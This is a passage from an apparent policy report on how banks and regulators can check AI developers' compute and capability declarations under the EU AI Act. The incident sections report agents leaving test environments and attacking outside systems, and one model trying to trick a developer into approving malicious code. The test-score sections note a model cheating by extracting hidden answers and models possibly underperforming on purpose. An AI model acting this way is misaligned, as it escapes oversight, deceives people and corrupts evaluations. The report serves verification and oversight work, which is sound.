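It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. The Act's definition partly supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. If the experts are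 right, a developer could lawfully omit some of the most serious failures of its unreleased models from its reports to the EU.

### The open letter on self-declarations

In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

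The letter accurately describes how the Act routinely works. The developer counts its own compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold, tests its own model and reports its own incidents. The Commission has the legal power to check these statements but may lack the people and equipment to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain wrote that report too, so it does not independently support the letter.

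The Commission has started to build some of this capacity. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is working on its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements about their most advanced models. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. The test environments will help the Commission check the capabilities developers declare, but not the compute figures they declare.

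### What developers have left out

A developer can fail its readers by stating a figure it knows to be wrong, leaving the figure out, publishing it months late or announcing that it no longer accepts the limit. An operator should treat these differently, because a lie casts doubt on the developer's other statements, whereas after an open change of policy the operator at least knows that it must reconsider.

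Omissions are the easiest failure to document, because outsiders can see that something is missing without knowing what it would have contained. For example, Euractiv reports that many developers had supplied only cursory information, or none, for the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires. The Commission's second set of requests went to companies that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some of these companies may have had time left, since the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

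The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures omissions more broadly. Its researchers score each major developer out of 100, giving one point for each item it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training compute, training data and the effects of models after release were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

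The fall in the average probably exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The low scores for compute matter more here, because a bank has no compute claim to check if the developer gives no figure. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than a developer competing to build the most capable model. The index awards points for disclosure, so a developer could score well with wrong figures.

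*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to assess 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

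A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. An operator can therefore learn more from the study about how much evidence companies gave for keeping their promises than about how often they broke them.

### Reports that came late

In 2025 Google and OpenAI released models without the safety reports that observers expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Google had told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

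Both companies justified the missing report by how they had classified the release, although customers could already use the models. In California, SB 53 now gives developers less room to avoid reporting this way. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and the law defines frontier models by their compute. But the developer also supplies the compute figure that determines whether the law applies.

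Late reporting of incidents is harder to judge, because a developer may not know what has happened. In mid-July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

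Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies had told the Commission before they made the incidents public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This suggests they were not hiding these particular incidents from the regulator.

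Virkkunen was less satisfied by November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Commission therefore had reason to doubt that the reports were complete, though what they contained may have been correct.

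The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem in the same month and noticed it sooner. Wright reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, including an attempt to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. Security staff spotted the activity in outgoing internet traffic and contained it within about an hour. The institute published a report on 4 August.

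These incidents are relevant to any limit on configuration, such as the "no internet access" condition in M's declaration. If M's agents found a way around it, the bank could keep declaring in good faith that M had no access until somebody checked the network traffic. The institute's staff were monitoring their network traffic, and an operator that promises the same limit should too.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

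In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, a level in its published safety framework. The group said that at this level the framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke its own published rules, and any statement that it followed them would be misleading.

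OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex had this second ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. When Fortune, which reported the dispute, asked the California attorney general's office about it, the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

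Without an official finding, this remains an allegation. The two sides mostly disagree about what OpenAI had promised, and an auditor with full access to the model could not settle that. OpenAI wrote the rule and then interpreted it in its own favour after the release. It may always have intended that reading, but a customer who had read the framework beforehand could reasonably have expected the safeguards. OpenAI should have stated in the framework whether high cyber capability alone was enough to require them.

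The dispute also shows how hard it is to prove that a developer has made a false statement. The Midas Project could make its case because both the framework and OpenAI's account of the release were public, but an outsider who suspected a false compute figure would have much less evidence. The small number of proven lies by AI developers is therefore weak evidence that they are honest about their unpublished figures.

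### A commitment that Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It removed this pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic published the new policy, so anyone could see that the commitment had changed. That is more honest than keeping a promise on a website and ignoring it. Anthropic's reason for the change is also understandable, because if one company stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. But the original pledge was most useful in that situation, since a company under no competitive pressure gives up little by pausing.

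State law would not have prevented the change, because even in Illinois a developer decides what to promise in its framework and when to revise it. A bank that chose Anthropic's models because of the pledge could have held Anthropic to it only if the pledge was in their contract with each other.

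## How far can a declared compute figure be checked from records?

A contract can make M's developer answerable for a false compute figure, but the bank still needs a way to detect one. It did not see the training, so it has to recalculate the figure from records. A regulator that stays outside the data centre has much the same problem. In 2025 Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit such figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not give the Commission's own position.

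### Estimating compute from the model or from the chips

The architecture-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6. For M, the formula gives the declared 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

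D counts a token each time the model is trained on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. If the developer entered only the size of its text collection for D, it would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

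P can also be misread, because only the weights used for each token count, and models called mixtures of experts use only some of theirs. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this rarely matters much. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and found a difference of about 6%.

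The hardware-based estimate uses the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues put U between 20% and 60% for language models.

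The Commission uses a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40% utilisation, each chip would do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so M would need about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 8,000 chips.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, but the Commission counts operations the same way at any precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit numbers but calculated its compute from the 16-bit peak would report about half the true figure.

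### What counts as training compute

A model's history usually includes several training runs and a lot of supporting work. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly changed its weights. If a model is not a systemic-risk model, only the compute that directly changed its weights counts.

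The 10^25 count therefore includes fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If the developer built M by merging other models or starting from existing weights, it must add the compute that went into those. It must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (text that a model writes for training), including discarded samples, unless that text is publicly accessible.

The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that produced only knowledge for its staff. It may also leave out the training of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, the developer need not count the larger model's training.

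Suppose one trillion of M's 15 trillion tokens were synthetic. The developer had another model of the same size generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. M's total rises to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the 1.4 × 10^24 used to generate synthetic text. They argue that a developer can reuse such text to train other models, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to count. Two honest developers could therefore give figures for M that differ by 22%. M's declaration covers "all training of these weights", which leaves open whether synthetic data generation counts, so its developer should name the counting rules it used and their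 date.

The exemption for distillation is harder to justify if the aim is to limit capability. M could have learned from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of that training would appear in M's total. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate any private text for M with the larger model, but that amount might be comparatively small.

The 6 × P × D formula can miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from the results. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A formula that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models trained to reason now generate many trial answers during training,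 so a checker should ask how many tokens the model generated as well as how many it trained on.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may also amend or withdraw them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave both thresholds in April 2026. That month Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. The second date may be a mistake for 18 July 2025, when the Commission issued the original text, and the law firm mentions no change to the counting rules.

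### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method if, in their own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. One reason for the margin is that developers may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when they can only forecast the total.

If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% error, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, so the model may have crossed the 10^25 threshold even though the developer followed the guidelines. To be sure of staying under the threshold with that error, a developer would have to declare less than about 7.7 × 10^24. M's figure of 6.3 × 10^24 meets this condition, since the true figure could be at most 8.2 × 10^24. If the developer had also counted the synthetic data in the example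 above, M's highest possible figure would be right at the threshold.

Other allowances can use up the remaining margin. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. If M's developer had left out that much, the actual total could be as high as 7.9 × 10^24, and a further 30% error would bring it to 10.2 × 10^24. The Commission has not adopted the 20% rule, but an operator's contract could easily combine similar tolerances by accident.

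Once a model is finished, the developer has its logs, so the bank does not have to accept 30% and should hold the developer to the 10% margin in M's declaration.

### Hiding another 5 × 10^24 FLOP

An honest error of 30% would not take M over its limit, but an undeclared second period of training could. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout and a power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the power used by servers, network and cooling. Actual power draw varies between data centres.

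| | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Days on 8,000 chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 23 | 6.2 GWh |
| Hidden training | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 million | 18 | 4.9 GWh |
| Total | 11.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | 41 | 11.1 GWh |

M has now exceeded its limit, but the true total is only 1.8 times the declared one. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work finding that architecture-based and hardware-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. In their own comparison of 23 estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, the average gap was a factor of 1.4. A checker who found a gap of a factor of 1.8 could not tell from its size whether the developer had lied.

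### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues' simplest check is to require both estimates and compare them. The developer holds nearly all the inputs, including the parameter count, token count, running time and utilisation. The AI Office can ask for them under the Act, but the bank needs a contractual right to them.

The check can catch careless errors. If a developer entered the size of its text collection instead of the tokens processed, or forgot a month of training, the chip-hours would be too high for the declared total. Erben and colleagues give a more than tenfold gap as an example of an implausible difference. That threshold is too loose for a limit like M's, where the declared figure and the ceiling differ by a factor of only 1.6.

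They also propose that regulators compare the threshold with the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. Suppose M's developer leaves the extra tokens out of one estimate but reports all its chip-hours in the other. The estimates are then 6.3 × 10^24 and 11.3 × 10^24, and their geometric mean is 8.4 × 10^24, so M would pass. Taking a mean makes sense when errors are random, but leaving out training always makes a developer's figure too low. To check a ceiling, the bank should use the higher estimate until the developer has explained the gap.

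The two estimates may also be less independent than they look. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the chips process per second, multiplied by the operations each token needs. If M's developer does this and then multiplies utilisation by the chips' running time and peak speed, the result is 6 × P × D again, and the estimates agree because both use the same token count. The bank learns more if it gets the chip-hours from someone other than the developer and applies the usual range of utilisation. For 4.4 million chip-hours on H100s using 16-bit numbers, a range of 20% to 60% gives between 3.1 × 10^24 and 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The declared figure falls within this range, and the top of the range is under the ceiling.

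A developer willing to falsify its records can make them all agree by removing the hidden training from every log it hands over. Erben and colleagues accept that this check would not detect fraud, because the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to confirm the records directly.

### Electricity

A checker can also estimate chip-hours from the electricity used. The data centre's owner and its power supplier both have meter readings. If the readings for M's training show about 6 GWh, they support the declared 4.4 million chip-hours. If they show 11 GWh, the developer needs to explain the difference.

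The calculation depends on the power draw per chip. If each chip actually drew 1.2 kilowatts, 6.2 GWh would supply 5.2 million chip-hours, 17% more than the table shows. The meter also doesn't measure utilisation directly, so the checker has to make the same assumption about it as before.

A meter that covers the whole site is much less useful. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 72 GWh in a 30-day month. The hidden training would take up less than 7% of that, and the developer could attribute it to other customers or to inference. If the hidden training happened at another site, the first site's readings would be accurate and show nothing unusual.

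The AI Act lets developers estimate the energy figure in their file for regulators. If a developer calculated that estimate from its own chip-hours, comparing the two figures checks only its arithmetic. Detailed EU rules on energy reporting are unlikely to come soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists the topic among those the Commission had given lower priority.

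### Cloud companies' records

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records show their number, type and hours of use. The company may also have data on the traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues say that access to tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a certain length of time is evidence of a large training run. The data would therefore help a checker distinguish training from other work, though not with certainty.

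A checker can use a bill to work out the most compute the customer could have used. If M's developer trained with 16-bit numbers, 4.4 million chip-hours at full speed would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the ceiling. No one trains at full speed, so a more realistic maximum is 60% of that, or 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which supports M's declaration. If the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the maximum would double to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the bank could not rule out a breach from the bill alone.

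Suppose the hidden training took place on the same account. The bill would show 7.9 million chip-hours. The developer could claim that its chips had run at 22% utilisation, which is low but within the usual range. That would imply it had paid for almost twice the chip time it would have needed at 40%, and the bank should ask why. The developer might instead say that it had used the other 3.5 million chip-hours for failed experiments or tests, which the Commission's rules let it leave out. To judge that explanation, the bank would need a log of each job, with hashes of any weights the job started from or produced.

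A developer that wants to hide training would more likely rent from a second cloud company. The first company's bill would then be correct, but it would leave out the compute rented from the second, which the first company wouldn't know about. Erben and colleagues recognise this problem, and also note that the check loses value when the developer and the cloud company are closely connected or the same firm. A developer that owns its data centre has no bill from an independent company.

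Regulators also face legal obstacles. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets them require this data from cloud companies, which have reasons to protect their customers' confidentiality. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company to supply the data as proof of compliance.

The bank's contract should require that the cloud company send a summary of chip types, hours and dates directly to the bank's auditor, so that the developer cannot edit it. The contract should also require the developer to list every company from which it rented chips while developing M. If the list later proves to have left out a supplier, the bank has evidence of a false statement without having to prove how many operations that supplier's chips performed.

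### Large customers and large clusters

A regulator looking for undeclared training first needs to know who has enough chips to do it. Erben and colleagues describe "know your customer" rules, under which cloud companies would identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The regulator could then ask a company identified this way why it had rented thousands of chips for a month without declaring a model.

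The cloud company would hold these records, which would show who could have trained a large model but not whether anyone did. A customer could avoid being identified this way by renting smaller amounts from several cloud companies, or by renting through firms that appear unrelated. To prevent this, the rules would need to cover who owns the firms, as money-laundering rules do, and the cloud companies would need to compare their records.

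Chips that a developer owns don't appear in cloud records. For those, Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large computing clusters from public announcements, mandatory reports from owners and chip sellers' records of large sales. Satellite images and power use could reveal unreported clusters, though they see this kind of monitoring as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

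A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included a reporting rule like this for clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Reaching that level would take about 101,000 H100s. M's 8,000 chips have only 8% of that capacity, but they could perform 10^25 FLOP in 37 days at 40% utilisation. A map of only the clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second would therefore leave out many that are large enough to break M's limit.

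A regulator that knew exactly how many chips one of the largest companies had would still not know whether a small share of them had been used for hidden training. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do 5 × 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours, although in practice they would not all work on one model. With only 2% of them, a company could do the same amount of training in three weeks.

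Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test results, since models trained with more compute generally do better. If M performed like models trained with ten times its declared compute, a regulator would have reason to ask for its records. But better data or distillation could also explain the result, and compute is a poor predictor of scores on individual tasks. At most, the method can help a regulator choose which developers to question.

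The bank can use little of this directly. It cannot compile a register of the world's chips, and it would struggle to find a developer's second supplier unless somebody told it. It can use the developer's logs, the cloud company's bill and the meter readings to establish that the declared training took about as much compute as the developer says. But it has to rely on the developer's list of suppliers, and the penalty for leaving one out, to trust that there was no other training.

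### A monthly cap on inference

An operator can declare a ceiling on the compute it uses to run a model. Unlike training, inference has no backward step, so it takes about 2 × P FLOP per token, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for M. A cap of 10^23 FLOP a month therefore allows about 7 × 10^11 tokens, or 24 billion a day.

The most useful record is a token log. The software that runs M can record the number of tokens in each request and the number M generated in reply, along with the time and the hash of the model. The checker adds up the input and output tokens, including any reasoning M generates before its answer, even if users never see it, and multiplies the total by 1.4 × 10^11. The result will be somewhat low for very long documents because the formula ignores the extra computation they require.

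For a very small operator, a list of chips may be enough to check the declared figure. An H100 working at its full 16-bit speed for 30 days performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, so an operator with fewer than 39 of them could not exceed the cap using 16-bit numbers. If it switched to 8-bit numbers, the safe number would be about 19 chips.

For M's bank, chip-hours alone would not be enough to check whether it kept within the cap. M's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so each copy needs at least two 80-gigabyte H100s, and the permitted 200 copies need at least 400. Those chips could perform about 10^24 operations in a month, which is ten times the cap, so the bank would keep within it only if they averaged less than 10% of their peak speed. A limit on the number of copies is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on inference compute.

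The operator writes the token log, so an outside checker needs something to compare it with. If the bank used M through a cloud company that charged by the token, the two firms would keep separate counts and have opposite interests in the size of the bill. A bank that runs M on its own machines for its own staff has no such bill, but its auditor could compare the log with electricity use and with the number of employees and automated processes that send requests. This would expose a log that was missing half the traffic, but probably not one that was missing 5%.

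The bank's log may also be an incomplete record of M's use, because someone could copy M's weights to another data centre and run them there without adding anything to the log. If the cap applied to M's use worldwide, the developer would have to add up every operator's reports, and each operator could vouch only for its own.

### How inference compute weakens the training figure

Legislators use training compute as a threshold because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. An operator can also make a model more capable without further training, by letting it do more computation on each task. M might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce 100 answers from which a program picks the best. Its training compute would still be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

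Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens, or 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Writing 100 of them takes 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. Under the monthly cap, the bank could still get 7 million answers this way. The cap limits the total work, but the bank can still concentrate it on a few difficult tasks, including ones that M would fail on the first attempt.

Erben and colleagues accept that a smaller model may reach advanced capabilities if it has more compute when it runs. They leave this compute out of the training threshold because the threshold is for developers, while the firms that use a model decide how much compute it runs with. That is reasonable for deciding which developers have legal duties. But an operator that reads "below 10^25 FLOP" as a sign that M has modest abilities could underestimate what M can do when it runs with more compute.

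Small amounts of further training can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68%. For M, 2% would be about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 hours on 8,000 chips. That is well within the 10% margin on M's declared compute, so comparing totals would not reveal it. The gain was on one narrow test, and M might not improve as much, but the hazardous-skills limit in M's declaration also concerns only one test.

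M's declaration has no limit on inference compute per task. If the bank wants one, the developer could add a line to the permitted configuration, such as at most 50,000 tokens per request and no automatic retries. The bank could enforce the limit in the settings of the software that runs M and use the token log to show that it had kept to the limit. The developer would also have to allow M at least that many tokens when measuring its hazardous-skills score.

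## Can a declared capability limit be checked from test records?

Training compute is a count of operations performed, so a checker with complete records can in principle recalculate it. M's other declared limit, a score below 40% on a hazardous-skills test, is harder to check. The test transcripts can confirm the score, but the bank wants to know whether M could give dangerous help, including to someone better at prompting it than the testers were.

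### Why inability is hard to show

If M solves a hard problem that it has not seen before, the testers know that it can solve that problem. If it fails, they know only that their attempt did not work, because a clearer prompt, another tool or more time to reason might have produced the answer.

Repeating the attempt helps a little. Suppose M has a 1% chance of completing a task each time it tries. Testers who run 100 attempts have a 37% chance of seeing only failures, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. If they run 500, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one success. In general, if all n attempts fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. After 100 failures, the success rate could therefore still be about 3%.

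This calculation applies only to further attempts of the same kind. If a different prompt would raise M's success rate to 50%, the testers would not find out by repeating the old prompt, however many times they ran it.

Correct answers need checking too, because they might be guesses or memorized from published answers. If each of the 400 questions offered four choices, guessing would produce about 100 correct answers, only a little below M's 124. The bank cannot tell from the score alone whether M is very weak in the subject or the testers set M up badly.

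A model may deliberately underperform on a test, or its developer may cause it to. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a capability limit when the people who ran the test wanted a low score.

The only claim in M's declaration is a score, and a checker can find that claim false. Whether a low score means M is harmless depends on how well the test conditions match what a capable user would do.

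### How far a score depends on the test conditions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received two very different scores on the same test on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents the test to the model, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember.

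In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

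| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better results also cost less. Within the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so testers can't assume that turning a setting up will raise the score.

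OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time, and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. If OpenAI had declared a ceiling of 30% for Sol, a checker using the official harness would have confirmed it, but Sol could have exceeded it for customers using OpenAI's recommended settings.

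ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to test every company's model the same way, which makes sense for comparing models. For a ceiling, the higher score matters more, because customers will use the features that the developer sells. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for settings that raised its score on a puzzle test, but a developer has no such reason to raise its score on a hazardous-skills test. If M's testers used a poor harness, M's developer might never look for a better one.

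Readers can also lose track of the test conditions once a score circulates. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding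 them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Its tests contain few tasks long enough to measure such a capable model. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. If OpenAI had declared a ceiling of 24 hours, Sol's best estimate under the usual scoring rule would have been below it, but part of the interval would have been above it.

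How to score cheating depends on what the limit is for. A company that wants to know if Sol can do honest engineering work should count the stolen answer as a failure. If the limit concerns hacking, the theft is evidence of a relevant skill, and counting it as a failure would understate what Sol can do.

### What a capability declaration must fix

M's declaration gives the test and the score but leaves the prompting methods to the supporting file. Two competent testers could follow that description and get different scores, so the developer needs to specify at least the conditions below.

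| Condition | Possible entry for M |
|---|---|
| Test version | Name and date, with a hash of the 400 questions and the answer key |
| Harness | Named version; keeps M's reasoning between steps and summarises old material |
| Tools | Every tool in the manifest; no internet access |
| Inference budget | Up to 50,000 tokens per question, one attempt |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for three weeks, using 100 separate practice questions; the method that scored highest |
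| Scoring rule | Chosen before the test; refusals and cheating listed separately |

The conditions, including the number of tokens, should be at least as favourable to M as the bank's own setup. A dollar budget would be a poor substitute for a token budget, since Astra's more expensive runs often scored lower.

Elicitation effort is the hardest condition to specify, because three weeks of work by people who know the model well may achieve more than three months by people who don't. The developer should therefore list each method the engineers tried and its score. If the last few methods raised the score from 22% to 31%, the engineers had probably not reached the limit of what M can do. If five different methods all scored between 29% and 31%, the bank has more reason to believe they reached it, though someone may find a better method after release.

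### Marking the transcripts again

A transcript records one attempt at a question, including M's reasoning, tool use and answer. A checker with the transcripts and the answer key can mark the test again.

Checking the marking need not take long. The developer marked 124 answers correct and 276 wrong. M breaks its limit at 160 correct answers, so if it did break the limit, at least 36 of the answers marked wrong must be right. If there were 36 such mistakes, a checker who re-marked 25 of the 276 answers, chosen at random, would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

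The checker should also find out why M failed. Suppose 40 of the wrong answers were refusals. If M could have answered all 40 correctly, it would have had 164 correct answers, or 41%. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, which the bank will want to know, but it does not show that M lacks the skill. An answer that M could not finish because a tool crashed or M ran out of tokens does not show a lack of skill either.

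The checker needs more than M's final answers to do this. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one without the usual refusals. A bank with only the score and the final answers could not have recalculated METR's three estimates, because it would not know which successes were honest.

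### Looking for missing runs

A developer might run a test ten times and hand over only the transcripts from the lowest-scoring run, all of them genuine. Suppose M's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of ten runs would on average be about 3 points below the mean, so a model that usually scores 42% could produce a run of 39%.

Invoices and electricity readings are little help here because a run is too small to stand out from the developer's other work. A run of 400 questions at 50,000 tokens each takes at most 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation would finish it in 15 minutes, or in less than three hours at a tenth of that speed.

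The developer can instead register its planned runs with the auditor before testing starts and send the hash of each transcript as soon as M finishes. The auditor then knows how many runs to expect and can detect later changes to the transcripts. But the developer could still practise on the real questions beforehand and register only the settings that gave a low score. A safer arrangement is for an outside body to keep the questions and run the test itself. ARC Prize does this with games it has not published, and documents its method in public code and a testing policy.

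### Comparing the score with a prediction

The developer can also predict M's score before the test, using results from smaller or earlier models, and deposit the prediction with the auditor. Suppose it predicts 42% to 50% and M scores 31%. The prediction may have been poor, or the testers may have failed to bring out M's full ability. The developer should investigate before it signs. Without a written prediction, it might welcome the low score and not investigate.

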